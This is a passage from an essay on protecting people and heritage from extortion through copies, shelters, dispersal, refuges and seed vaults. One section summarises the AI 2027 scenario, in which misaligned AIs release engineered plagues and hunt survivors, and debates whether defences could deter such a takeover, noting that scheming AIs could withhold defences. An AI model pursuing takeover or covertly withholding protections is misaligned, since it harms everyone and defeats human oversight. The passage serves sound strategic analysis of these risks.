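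The institute has since digitised nearly all its manuscripts and keeps backups on servers elsewhere. HMML and its partners have photographed private collections since 2013, in up to 12 studios. Cataloguing the images takes much longer. By March 2024 cataloguers had described 11,344 of the more than 41,000 digitised manuscripts from Haidara's own library, according to HMML's *Cataloging progress on the Mamma Haidara Library, in Tombouctou, Mali* (2024). An uncatalogued image still preserves the text, but scholars can make little use of it.

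Copies should be kept far from the originals, as Gaza's experience shows. Abdul Latif Abu Hashem and Haneen Al-Amassi received a UNESCO prize in September 2026 for work that included digitising more than 25,000 manuscript pages with support from the British Library. *Sous les ruines de Gaza, deux spécialistes sauvent des manuscrits menacés* (Gary, 2026) reports that part of the archive of Al-Amassi's organisation, Eyes on Heritage, remains under the rubble of a tower block in Gaza.

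Brazil's National Museum in Rio de Janeiro had copied far too little of its collection of about 20 million items when it burned on 2 September 2018. Early reports put the loss at 90 percent, but Smithsonian magazine's *Brazil Lost 80 Percent of Its National Museum Collection in One Night* puts it at more than 16 million objects, or 80 percent. The herbarium and the main library survived because the museum kept them in other buildings.

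Artnet News lists the first recordings of indigenous music among the losses. A recording is close to what Goodman called an allographic work, since a good duplicate plays the same sounds, and duplicating the museum's sound archive would have cost very little compared with what the fire destroyed. Insects, fossils and ceramics are harder to copy, because researchers want to measure, dissect and sample them in ways that nobody thought of when they were collected, and a scan of a beetle, for example, contains no DNA. The museum should have copied its sound recordings and field notes first, and dispersed its specimens.

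### Rebuilding Warsaw, Mostar, Palmyra and Bamiyan

By early 1945 German forces had destroyed more than 85 percent of Warsaw's historic centre, much of it deliberately after the 1944 uprising. Poles rebuilt the Old Town within about a decade. They worked from measured drawings that staff and students of the city's technical university had made before the war and hidden from the occupiers, and from street scenes by the eighteenth-century court painter Bernardo Bellotto. The rebuilt district is faithful in outline but not in every detail, because Bellotto had embellished some of the buildings he painted and the architects put modern flats behind the old façades. UNESCO added the Old Town to its World Heritage List in 1980 as an outstanding example of a near-total reconstruction.

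Croat forces shelled the sixteenth-century Ottoman bridge in Mostar, Bosnia and Herzegovina, until it fell on 9 November 1993. Masons rebuilt it with new stone from the original local source, because most of the blocks that divers raised from the river were too damaged to use. It reopened in July 2004. When UNESCO listed the bridge and old town in 2005, it emphasised reconciliation between communities more than the age of the stone.

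The replica of Palmyra's Monumental Arch gave viewers in other countries an impression of the original but restored nothing to the people who lived beside the ruins. Islamic State blew up the Roman arch in Syria in October 2015. The following April, the Oxford-based Institute for Digital Archaeology unveiled a marble version in London's Trafalgar Square, about six metres high and two thirds of the original's size. Machines had carved it from a computer model based on photographs. It was later shown in other cities, including New York and Dubai. Supporters presented it as defiance of Islamic State, while critics complained that the carving was smooth and simplified and that Syrians had too little say.

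Experts still disagree about whether to rebuild the Buddhas at Bamiyan. The German branch of ICOMOS, an international body of conservation professionals, favoured reassembling the surviving fragments with as little new material as possible. In 2013 its team built supports resembling feet for the smaller Buddha, and UNESCO had the work stopped. Opponents of rebuilding argue that too much of the carved surface is dust, and that the empty niches are now a historical record of the Taliban's destruction of the statues. Some Afghans have wanted at least one statue rebuilt, partly to attract visitors. Since returning to power in 2021, the Taliban have charged tourists to see the niches.

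The case against rebuilding goes back at least to 1849, when the English critic John Ruskin called restoration "a Lie from beginning to end" because nobody can bring back the hand and eye of the dead workman. Under the Venice Charter, which conservation professionals adopted in 1964, restoration must stop where conjecture begins. On this view, a rebuilt town may be good, but it is a new creation of the twentieth century, and people who treat it as the old town have stopped noticing what they lost.

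The Nara Document on Authenticity is the main support for the view that authenticity does not depend only on original material. Forty-five experts wrote it at a meeting in Nara, Japan, in November 1994, partly because a test based on original material made places like Ise look like fakes. They concluded that people can judge authenticity by form and design, materials, use and function, traditions and techniques, location and setting, and spirit and feeling, and that no fixed criteria suit every culture. The Mostar bridge does well on nearly all of these and falls short mainly because it lacks its original stones. The Palmyra replica matches the original approximately in form and in little else.

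The weakness of the Nara approach is that it assigns no weights to the different aspects of authenticity, so supporters of rebuilding can emphasise use and spirit while opponents emphasise materials. But it correctly identifies the dispute as being about which aspects matter most. Someone who loved Warsaw's Old Town as a place to live and meet got much of it back in the 1950s, while someone who loved its medieval masonry did not. These two people could agree on every fact about the rebuilding and still disagree about how much had been recovered.

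This matters for extortion because a victim compares the world after an attack with the world before it. The new meaning that a rebuilt place gains reduces the loss if the victim is willing to weigh it against what was destroyed. Many Poles are probably prouder of the rebuilt Old Town than they would have been of an undamaged one, so for them its new meaning counts. A victim who thinks that nothing can compensate for the original will count only what the copy restores. Even a victim who counts the new meaning has to subtract the cost of rebuilding and the years without the building.

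### Invented detail and control over copies

Records nearly always have gaps, and software can now fill them convincingly. Aeneas, a model from Google DeepMind and university historians, suggests missing words in damaged Latin inscriptions. *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2025) reports that for gaps of up to ten characters, the model's top 20 suggestions included the right answer 73 percent of the time. In the other 27 percent, all 20 were wrong, though each might look like plausible Latin. The suggestions help a historian who treats them as candidates, but pasting the top one into the record as the original text would do harm.

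Software that fills in missing parts of pictures and buildings can invent details. A model trained on thousands of temples will give a missing column a typical capital, even if the original was unusual. Researchers may then study the invented capital, and later models may learn from it. A repair that people can see and remove is safer. *Physical restoration of a painting with a digitally constructed mask* (2025), by the engineer Alex Kachkine, describes using software to work out the missing parts of a damaged fifteenth-century panel, printing them on a thin film and laying it over the paint. The film filled 5,612 damaged areas in about three and a half hours, and a conservator can remove it. Heritage owners can make digital models similarly reversible by keeping the raw scans untouched and marking every surface that software has guessed.

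A copy helps owners recover lost material only if they can get it. SUCHO describes itself as "data-sitting" and intends to return the files to Ukrainian institutions, but until then it depends on donations to pay for storage. In Mali, some families oppose digitisation altogether, according to Sahelien's *Mali : Timbuktu manuscripts find new life in Bamako*. They may fear that once images are online, nobody will need to come to them. Their refusal keeps control in the family, but the text can be lost with the paper. A foreign holder of a copy gains some leverage over the owner, as foreign electricity suppliers do over Ukraine. Owners can limit this leverage by placing copies with several holders under written agreements.

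### How much a copy takes off the demand

The table applies the exposure formula to the earlier example, in which exposure without any copy is 400, to give a rough sense of the effect. The shares are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

| Good and copy | Share of value restored | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Published text, many copies | 98% | 8 |
| Manuscript library, every page photographed | 70% | 120 |
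| Historic town, full surveys and a faithful rebuilding | 50% | 200 |
| Manuscript library, one fifth photographed | 14% | 344 |
| Painting, perfect image | 10% | 360 |

An extortionist who demanded 150 from the manuscript library should get nothing if the librarians have photographed every page, but would probably be paid if they have photographed only a fifth. Partial copying works better if the librarians start with the most valuable texts. Even a perfect image would do little to reduce the painting's exposure to extortion.

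How much a copy reduces exposure to extortion also depends on who would pay. If a fully photographed manuscript burns, a historian who wants the text may lose almost nothing, while the family that has guarded it for ten generations may lose nearly everything. Because an extortionist can choose to threaten the family, the exposure that matters is that of the people who have something to hand over and for whom the copy is the poorest substitute.

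A replica can also protect the original by taking its place in public. Florence moved Michelangelo's *David* indoors in 1873 and later put a marble copy in the square where it had stood. This makes an attack on the original less likely to succeed, and it works even for originals that no copy can replace, though visitors to the square see only the copy.

Copies cannot reduce an attacker's demands when the attacker makes none. In March 2001 a Taliban envoy told American journalists that his government had destroyed the Bamiyan statues in anger after foreigners offered money for them while Afghans faced starvation. The Taliban were not asking for a concession, so a perfect scan in Zurich would have given them no reason to stop. Copies can still frustrate an attacker who wants to erase a people's past, but only if they can preserve what the attacker wants to erase.

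## Sheltering and dispersing people

People, unlike paintings and manuscripts, can move or take cover when they learn that an attack is coming. How much this reduces exposure to extortion depends on what the people who might concede want to save. If a government mainly wants its nation to survive, keeping a few thousand citizens in a safe place might be enough, but sheltering other people does not make a mother less exposed to threats against her son.

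### Saving a group and saving its members

Suppose a million people live in one city, and an attacker has a weapon that would kill everyone there. If the people move to ten distant towns of 100,000 each, the same weapon threatens only 100,000 of them. The attacker would need nine more weapons to threaten the whole million again, so moving helps a great deal if weapons are scarce but very little if they are cheap.

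The table below assumes that each weapon works four times in five, independently of the others.

| Where the million live | Weapons | Average deaths | Chance that at least one community survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One city | 1 | 800,000 | 20% |
| Ten towns | 1 | 80,000 | 100% |
| One city | 10 | Nearly 1,000,000 | Almost none |
| Ten towns | 10, one for each town | 800,000 | 89% |

As with the ten sites in the earlier example, if the attacker has a weapon for each town, the average loss is as high as it was before people dispersed, but the chance of losing everyone falls from 80 percent to 11 percent. A ruler who cared only about the nation's survival would have about a seventh of the old exposure, while the mother's exposure would be unchanged. Elected governments answer to voters like her, so most of a democracy's exposure probably comes from threats to individual lives.

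Even when their country survives, evacuees may also lose much of what made them a community, including their farms and churchyards. More than 400,000 Finns, about 12 percent of the population, fled the territory that Finland lost in its wars with the Soviet Union, according to *Finns who survived Soviet bombings are training the next generation* (Burrows, 2026). One of them, now 92, remembers soldiers giving her family an hour to pack. When she looked back, she saw her home burning, because the Finnish army did not want to leave anything for the enemy.

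### Shelters in Finland, Switzerland and Israel

Shelters protect people close to home by shrinking the area in which a weapon kills. If a bomb kills people in ordinary houses up to 6 km away but people in shelters only up to 3 km away, sheltering reduces the deadly area from 113 to 28 square kilometres. In an evenly populated city, the bomb would then kill a quarter as many people.

Finland passed its first shelter law in 1939, two weeks before the Soviet invasion, according to the Czech Television report *Finské bunkry inspirují nejen Evropu. Jsou v nich hřiště i bazény* (ČT24, May 2026). Builders have had to put shelters under apartment blocks and offices since the 1950s, and the rule now applies to buildings of more than 1,200 square metres. The owner pays for the shelter, which adds 1.5 to 4 percent to the cost of a new apartment block. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland counted its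 shelters and found 50,500 (Reuters, 2023), with room for 4.8 million people, about 85 percent of the population.

A Finnish interior ministry study, republished by IEU Monitoring (2025), found that 91 percent of the country's shelters could withstand conventional weapons and 83 percent gave adequate protection against gas and radiation. In peacetime, owners use many of them as storerooms, sports halls or swimming pools, and by law have 72 hours to prepare them for use as shelters. In 245 inspection records, the study found a few shelters that would miss the deadline, for reasons such as a broken sewer valve.

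Switzerland has gone further. Swissinfo's *Truth or tale* reports about 370,000 shelters with up to nine million places, roughly one for each resident. Most are in private buildings, and only about 5,000 are public, according to de Thier's *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running* (2026). The standard shelter has reinforced concrete walls, a blast door, an emergency exit and a ventilation system with gas filters. Residents should be able to walk to their assigned place within 30 minutes. But 29 percent of them commute, and the authorities are still studying how to protect people who are far from home when an attack begins.

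A shelter place costs an average of 1,400 francs, or about 23 francs a year over 60 years. For someone willing to spend 7 million francs to prevent one death, which is within the range that rich governments use, a place is worth the cost if it lowers a resident's yearly risk of dying by more than about 3 in a million. If the yearly chance of a major attack is one in a thousand and shelters would save one resident in a hundred during an attack, they lower the yearly risk by 10 in a million, so the programme is worth the cost.

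Both countries designed their systems for a war that people could see coming. When a missile arrives in minutes, seventy-two hours is too long and a shelter half an hour's walk away is too far. Asko Muhonen, the retired colonel who organised a civil defence exercise in the Finnish city of Kuopio in September 2026, told Burrows that Ukrainians sometimes have only a few minutes to reach a metro station or an underground car park. He concluded that people need a shelter they can reach easily, even if it couldn't withstand a nuclear attack. Kuopio's largest shelter holds 7,000 people, but most of them would have to travel to it.

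Israel has planned for very short warnings. Residents near Gaza have about 15 seconds between the siren and when a rocket arrives, and residents of Tel Aviv have about 90. The building code has required a reinforced concrete room in every new home since the early 1990s, after Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israeli cities. But the rule does not cover older homes, and the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, reported in 2020 that more than a quarter of the population had no adequate shelter near home. Bedouin villages in the Negev desert have very few shelters, and the only person seriously hurt by Iran's missile and drone attack of April 2024 was a seven-year-old girl from one of them.

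### How many lives shelters save

Germany's V-1 and V-2 attacks on London in 1944 and 1945 come close to a natural experiment on the value of warning and shelter. The V-1 flying bomb and the V-2 rocket each carried roughly a tonne of explosive. Londoners could hear a V-1 coming and take cover, but the V-2 fell faster than sound and gave no warning. Each V-1 that reached London killed about two or three people on average, and each V-2 killed about five. Other differences also affected these averages. A single V-2 killed 168 people at a crowded Woolworths, and many Londoners had left during the V-1 attacks. Still, the figures suggest that a few seconds' warning and somewhere to hide can prevent perhaps half of the deaths.

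The evidence from Nagasaki is more dramatic but covers fewer people. The city had dug tunnel shelters for about a third of its population, but only about 400 people were inside when the atomic bomb fell on 9 August 1945. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that people properly placed in the tunnels survived, even almost directly below the explosion, and concluded that shelters can protect those who reach them against anything but a direct hit. Nearly everyone else in that part of the city died, so the main failure was the lack of warning.

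More recent figures from Israel are harder to interpret because air defences and shelters both reduce deaths. In June 2025, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel in 12 days and killed about 30 people, most of whom were not in a protected space. Israeli and American defences shot down most of the missiles. Some people died inside reinforced rooms that took direct hits.

A direct hit on a large shelter can kill far more people than a hit on a house. In February 1991, American bombs pierced the roof of the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad and killed more than 400 civilians. The United States said it had taken the building for a military command post. The Swiss official in charge of shelters told Swissinfo that "if someone was determined to kill civilians in a shelter, it might work". Gathering people in one strong place protects them against stray and indiscriminate fire, but gives an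 extortionist with a precise and powerful weapon a better target. Many small shelters, such as the Israeli rooms and the private Swiss cellars, combine hardening with dispersal.

Shelters also do little about threats to the services people need when they leave. Sweden's shelters have room for about seven million people and are suitable for stays of at least three days, but the authorities don't stock them with food, according to *Good to know about civil defence shelters*, guidance from the country's civil defence agency, MCF. The head of a Finnish electricity company told Burrows that households should be able to manage for 72 hours without help, because his company cannot guard against every threat.

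### Moving factories and people out of cities

The United States tried to disperse the targets in its cities early in the Cold War. In August 1951 President Truman announced that the government would steer new defence plants away from crowded industrial areas. Officials advised companies to build 10 to 20 miles from likely targets and rewarded those that did with tax write-offs, defence contracts and scarce materials. The government could not order private companies to move, and it left existing factories where they were. Members of Congress from older industrial regions feared losing jobs to other states, so the government promised to disperse plants within each region, which kept new factories fairly near old ones.

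The hydrogen bomb made those distances inadequate. The reach of a blast grows with the cube root of the bomb's power. The 15-megaton bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in March 1954 was 750 times as powerful as the 20-kiloton bomb dropped on Nagasaki, so its blast reached about nine times as far. If the smaller bomb wrecks ordinary buildings a mile away, the larger one wrecks them about nine miles away. The test also spread dangerous fallout over about 7,000 square miles.

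The number of weapons grew even faster than their reach. The Soviet Union had a few dozen warheads at most when Truman announced the policy and about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. Keeping pace would have taken thousands of new towns. American factories and families did move to the suburbs in the 1950s, but mainly because of cars, new highways and cheap mortgages.

In the 1970s officials turned to plans for evacuating people once war seemed close. Under crisis relocation planning, about 150 million Americans, two thirds of the population, would have driven from cities and military areas to small towns over several days. In 1982 the Reagan administration asked for $4.2 billion over seven years for a civil defence programme built around this plan. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) claimed the programme could help 80 percent of the population survive a nuclear war. Congress provided only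 part of the money, dozens of local governments refused to take part, and FEMA dropped the plan in the mid-1980s.

The most obvious problem was timing. A Soviet missile needed about half an hour to reach the United States, so the plan could work only if the crisis built up slowly and the president ordered an evacuation days before an attack. The host towns also had too little food and too few fallout shelters, and evacuees would have had to dig many of these on arrival. Opponents added that an evacuation might itself convince Moscow that an American attack was coming. The Soviet Union also had enough warheads to target the host towns.

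Even a successful evacuation can't last indefinitely, and an extortionist can exploit this by waiting or by repeating the threat. Britain moved about 1.5 million people, mostly children, out of its cities in three days in September 1939. Hardly any bombs fell in the following months, and by January hundreds of thousands had gone home, months before the heavy bombing began. If it costs 100 dollars a day to keep one person away from home and work, moving 150 million people for two weeks costs 210 billion dollars, whether or not an attack follows.

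Israel has faced a smaller version of this problem. When Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, began firing across the border in October 2023, Israel evacuated about 60,000 people from its northern towns. This almost certainly saved lives, but most of the evacuees stayed away for over a year. Hezbollah said it would stop firing when the war in Gaza ended. Israel did not accept this condition, and in September 2024 it made the residents' return an official war aim and escalated its attacks on Lebanon. The evacuation had replaced a danger to residents' lives with prolonged displacement, which the government also found intolerable.

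A state can sometimes protect people by moving a likely target away from them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rival powers to sabotage any AI project that seems likely to give one state dominance, first by hacking and, as a last resort, with missiles. They recommend putting large AI data centres in remote areas so that an attack on one would not kill city dwellers, just as the nuclear powers put missile silos far from major cities.

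Building new data centres away from cities costs little and avoids the problems that defeated industrial dispersal, since a data centre needs few workers. However, it shifts risk onto the people who live near the new sites, and it protects cities only from attacks aimed at the data centres. The escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues sketch includes strikes on the power plants that supply data centres, which may supply towns too, and at the top it includes threats to things unrelated to AI. An attacker willing to go that far can threaten a city wherever the data centres are. Burying the data centres would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose burial in any case, because their scheme depends on each side being able to disable the other's projects.

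### Refuges for a global catastrophe

Refuges aim to preserve humanity even if most people die, so they are worth the most to someone who cares about future generations and almost nothing to people who would not be inside.

Many communities might already serve as refuges. Suppose that a thousand isolated groups, such as island villages, polar stations and submarine crews, each have a 1 percent chance of surviving some catastrophe. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. Adding a purpose-built refuge with an 80 percent chance of surviving would lower this to about one in 116,000, a tiny gain in absolute terms.

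Nick Beckstead, then a philosopher at Oxford, reached a similarly cautious conclusion in *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015). Governments already have bunkers, some submarines are always at sea, and some peoples have little contact with the outside world. A new refuge would make the difference only if a catastrophe killed all these groups or left them unable to rebuild, but spared the refuge and left the Earth habitable. Beckstead thought few familiar risks fit this description.

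Karim Jebari, a Swedish philosopher, was more enthusiastic in *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy* (2015). He was mostly concerned with unforeseen disasters whose probabilities nobody can calculate. Engineers deal with such uncertainty by adding safety barriers that work whatever the cause of the accident. Jebari proposed isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges as a similar barrier for humanity. People would live in them all the time, so the refuges would not depend on a warning.

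The disagreement is largely about common-cause failure. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a disease reaches every island and submarine crew, because all of them receive visitors or supplies. A thousand more ordinary communities would not help, but a refuge that always quarantined its supplies and had an 80 percent chance of staying free of infection would cut the chance of extinction from 5 percent to 1 percent. Jebari's refuges are valuable if such a hazard is plausible, and engineered diseases have made it more plausible since 2015. The refuges would still be expensive to run, and competent people willing to live underground for years may be hard to find.

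Whole countries could also serve as refuges, with less hardship. In a 2020 article in *Risk Analysis*, New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson scored 20 island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic, based on factors such as population, location, resources and social stability. Australia ranked first, New Zealand second and Iceland third. Their later study of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, also put Australia and New Zealand near the top because they produce much more food than they eat.

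During the 1918 influenza pandemic, a ship from Auckland carried the disease to Western Samoa, where it killed about a fifth of the population. The governor of neighbouring American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of it. Isolation would be harder for an island today because it relies on imported fuel, medicines and machine parts. New Zealand, for example, closed its only oil refinery in 2022. Australia hosts military facilities used by the United States, which could make it a target in a nuclear war. These rankings measure how well a country would cope with a hazard that spreads by itself, but an attacker trying to kill everyone would give special attention to the top-ranked islands.

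Recent work on engineered pandemics has moved towards protecting people where they live. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who directs biosecurity grants at a large philanthropic funder, set out a plan that relies on durable respirators, cleaner air in buildings, early detection and medical treatments. Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, works on better respirators and far-ultraviolet lamps that inactivate airborne germs in occupied rooms.

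One way to protect a home is to blow filtered air into it with a fan. A high-efficiency filter stops about 99.97 percent of particles. The fan keeps the air pressure higher inside than outside, so air leaks out through cracks instead of in. Without it, a room that drew 1 percent of its air through cracks would let in about 33 times as many particles that way as through the filter. Swiss shelters already use filters and excess pressure, but they suit stays of days or weeks, and a pandemic may last for years. People would also have to go out to keep power, water and food supplies running, which is why the plan relies heavily on respirators. Unlike a refuge, these measures would protect individual lives as well as the species.

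### Defending people against a hostile AI

In his essay on strategy-stealing, Paul Christiano worried about an engineered plague released by an AI that does not need living humans. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, a coalition of AIs releases engineered diseases in 2030 that kill most people within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

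Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that better defences would prevent anything like such a clean victory. He points out that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers by 2030 while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He thinks that if AI can cover fields with factories by then, the second-best AI can install filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

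Buterin's main calculation concerns how many people each infected person goes on to infect. Cleaner air might reduce this number by a factor of 4, immediate notice of infection by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Measles is among the most contagious diseases known, and each case infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 gives between 0.67 and 1, so an outbreak would shrink or at worst hold steady. The arithmetic works only if the three measures do not overlap and nearly everybody has them. An attacker would also try to design something more contagious than measles. Buterin treats these factors as a starting point, far below what is theoretically possible.

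Buterin argues that a high probability of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking at all, though he does not claim that people would come through such a war unharmed. This deterrence by denial rests on three conditions. The attacker must not control the police and other forces that protect people physically, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or dominate public information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. Buterin therefore wants governments to "armor the sheep" more and rely less on hunting down all the wolves.

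Kokotajlo reposted the essay with comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He agrees that armour is preferable when it is an option, but says that sometimes it isn't. Societies hunt murderers, for example, because they couldn't feasibly give everyone enough body armour to make murder impossible. He expects the same to be true of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs are trustworthy.

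Kokotajlo also doubts that a trustworthy rival AI would exist to build the armour. In his scenario, the leading systems are all misaligned, and their makers have bought up or outcompeted everyone else. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, adds that AIs planning a takeover could choose not to develop the defences that would stop them. Kokotajlo thinks a trustworthy AI six months behind would probably lose. Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that a six-month delay seems tolerable, because the attacker would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover.

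If people already own AI that obeys them, as the strategy-stealing argument assumes, much of this dispute disappears. Kokotajlo concedes that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, such as a bioweapon, and that a friendly AI could deploy the countermeasures quickly enough. But he points out that surviving the first strike is different from winning the war. Even with filters in every building and a secure power grid, he says, France would have to beat an army of robots built by the United States and China.

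An extortionist can make a threat without being able to kill everyone or win a war. If filters and early detection cut the share of people whom an engineered disease could kill from 95 percent to 5 percent, exposure would fall nineteenfold and humanity would almost certainly survive, but more than 400 million people could still die. Buterin's defences would protect humanity as a whole far better than each person in it, and Kokotajlo's comparison with murder applies mainly to the people whom the defences miss. Threats against those people would still have to be stopped, just as police have to stop an attacker who threatens to shoot a single hostage.

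### Space settlement

Settling other planets is the most ambitious form of dispersal. Once a colony on Mars no longer needed anything from Earth, it could survive a war or plague that killed everyone here. Until then, it would depend on shipments of spare parts and medicines, and whoever controlled the shipments could extort the colonists. Almost everyone now alive would remain on Earth, so for a long time space settlement would do much more for humanity's survival than for the safety of individual people.

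People disagree about whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage over longer distances. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that space warfare favours defence, but he is not as confident. One commenter on his talk puts the chance that defence has the advantage in most respects at perhaps 80 percent. On that view, leaving the locust-like rivals alone would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average, because people could hold what they had already settled in the other 80 percent of cases.

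Defenders have an advantage against an invader who wants to occupy a distant star system, because the invader has to carry enough fuel to speed up and slow down again, while the defenders can draw on the energy of their whole star. An attacker who only wants to destroy doesn't need to slow down. If a projectile is launched at 99 percent of the speed of light from ten light-years away, the light from the launch arrives after 10 years and the projectile after 10.1, so the defenders have about 37 days to react, and only if they notice the launch at once. Thousands of small habitats could move out of the way, which a planet cannot do, so dispersal within each system would matter as well as the distance between systems. This threat is the most relevant to extortion, since an extortionist needs to be able to destroy a settlement but not to capture it.

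As on Earth, shared software could undo the benefit of dispersal. Settlers could avoid this by running different systems and checking messages from elsewhere before acting on them, though they would lose some convenience.

The commenter on Carlsmith's talk also raises vacuum decay. Some physicists think empty space may not be in its most stable state. If so, a strong enough disturbance might create a bubble of more stable space, which would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether this is possible, or whether any technology could cause it. If one could, somebody with very few resources could threaten everyone, and the targets would have no warning of an attack. The commenter concludes that people would need to police such technology everywhere, which becomes harder the more widely they spread.

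Only extreme distance would help against vacuum decay. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, light that leaves our galaxy today will never reach galaxies more than about 16 billion light-years away, and neither would a bubble of decayed vacuum. Settlers who left in opposite directions could eventually live so far apart that nothing one group did could affect the other. The journey would take billions of years, and a single bubble could destroy them all before they finished it.

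## Protected reserves, seed vaults and safe areas

Distance can protect seeds stored in the Arctic or a colony in space. Owners can also guard a place or persuade governments to put it off limits by law. Some reserves hold copies of living things, some hold the living things themselves, and some are supposed to keep armies away from people or monuments.

### The seed vault on Svalbard

Genebanks keep samples of crop varieties and their wild relatives as seed, including many varieties that farmers no longer grow. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008 on an Arctic archipelago, stores duplicates for them. The seeds are kept inside a mountain, reached by a 120-metre tunnel, in sealed foil pouches at −18 °C, the temperature genebanks use for their own long-term stocks. According to NordGen, the Nordic genebank that runs the vault, well-dried seeds of the longest-lived species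 can survive for centuries at this temperature. The surrounding permafrost reduces the energy needed for cooling, and if the cooling system failed, the chambers would warm only slowly, to a few degrees below freezing.

A deposit in February 2026 brought the vault's total past 1.38 million samples, just under a third of its capacity of 4.5 million, according to News Ghana's *Arctic Seed Vault Hits 1.3 Million Samples in Historic 2026 Deposit* (2026). A sample contains 500 seeds on average. Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault* compares the arrangement to a safety deposit box. Each genebank still owns its boxes, and only it may withdraw them. This limits the leverage a foreign holder of a copy would otherwise gain, although the owner still has to trust Norway to return the boxes.

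The vault is a single site, so someone could threaten to destroy everything in it. But nearly all the samples are duplicates, so destroying them would do little lasting harm while the originals survive. The FAO, the United Nations food agency, describes the vault as an extra layer of security that does not replace the genebanks.

The war in Syria was the first real test of this kind of backup. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept 141,052 samples near Aleppo, including wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas from the region where farming began. It sent 116,476 of them to Svalbard between 2008 and 2014. Staff sent another 13,939, which had no duplicates anywhere, to Turkey in an emergency shipment. When the last staff left the site in 2014, more than 90% of the collection had a copy abroad. Armed groups later occupied the building, and long power cuts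 have probably damaged any seed still inside. If one of those groups had threatened to burn the collection, ICARDA would have had little reason to pay.

ICARDA was not preparing for war when it began depositing seeds in Svalbard. A member of its staff told Nature Asia that "it was very good that we began depositing the seeds back then". Most of the backup came from routine copying in peacetime, because shipping seed out of Aleppo during the fighting was slow. Only about 14,000 of the samples reached Svalbard after the war started.

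ICARDA withdrew its seeds in three batches, in 2015, 2017 and 2019, and set up new genebanks in Terbol, Lebanon, and Rabat, Morocco. The seeds from the first two batches germinated well, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019). Each sample held only a few hundred seeds, too few to hand out to breeders, so staff had to plant it, harvest it and store the new seed. They regrew more than 30,000 samples a year. Some species needed cages to keep out stray pollen, with bumblebees inside to pollinate the plants. By September 2020 staff had regrown all the samples from Svalbard and sent 81,007 fresh duplicates back to the vault. Withdrawing a backup leaves the owner without one for a time, so it helped that the later batches stayed in the vault while staff regrew the first ones.

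By April 2020 the new genebanks held 144,907 samples, slightly more than Aleppo had, but with some gaps. The pea collection, for example, was about a third smaller than before the war, although staff may not have finished regrowing it. Producing enough seed of everything will take until about 2030. In the exposure formula, u was close to zero for most of the collection, but breeders lost years of easy access to it.

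Ukraine started backing up its seeds later than ICARDA did. Its national collection has more than 154,300 samples, and after the full-scale invasion officials moved 51,000 of them to the west of the country, where a permanent backup centre opened at the end of 2025. In October 2026 Ukraine sent 773 samples to Svalbard, its second deposit there and its first since the invasion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault* (2026). Officials say that about 10 percent of the collection has now been transferred there. The western centre protects seeds from the fighting near the front, but missiles can still reach it, so the remaining nine tenths are more exposed than ICARDA's collection was when its staff left.

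Some crops cannot be stored in the vault. Cocoa and mango seeds die if they dry out, and growers propagate potatoes and bananas from pieces of plant because seedlings do not match their parents. Genebanks keep these crops as living plants in fields, as plantlets in test tubes or as tissue in liquid nitrogen, all of which require more labour and more reliable power than a cold room.

### Frozen cells and what they leave out

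Animal cells need much colder storage than seeds. San Diego Zoo's Frozen Zoo, which the geneticist Kurt Benirschke founded in the 1970s, keeps living cells from more than 10,000 animals in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. Scientists have used such cells to restore lost genetic variety to the black-footed ferret. Every black-footed ferret alive in 2020 descended from seven animals. That December, scientists cloned a female called Willa, who had died in 1988 without living descendants, and a second clone of her produced kits in 2024. The clones developed in eggs from domestic ferrets and inherited a small part of their DNA from them, so they are not exact copies of Willa.

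In a 2024 *BioScience* paper, Mary Hagedorn of the Smithsonian Institution and colleagues proposed storing frozen cells in a vault on the Moon. Some craters near the south pole never receive sunlight and stay below −196 °C without power, whereas nowhere on Earth is naturally cold enough. Few attackers could reach the vault, and war or disaster on Earth would not harm it. But its owners might not be able to reach it either, especially after a disaster that ended spaceflight, and they would need to protect the cells from radiation on the way there. A second liquid nitrogen store on another continent would cost far less and protect against nearly everything that threatens the first one.

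A frozen cell carries an animal's genes but not what the animal would have learned from its parents. The Hawaiian crow died out in the wild in 2002. Between 2016 and 2019 biologists released 30 captive-bred birds, after training them to fear the native hawk that preys on them. Most died, several killed by hawks, and in 2020 the biologists took the last five back into captivity. Researchers trying to produce a northern white rhino from frozen sperm hope for a calf while the last two females are alive, partly so that it can learn the subspecies' behavior from them. Neither female can carry a pregnancy, so a southern white rhino would have to carry the calf.

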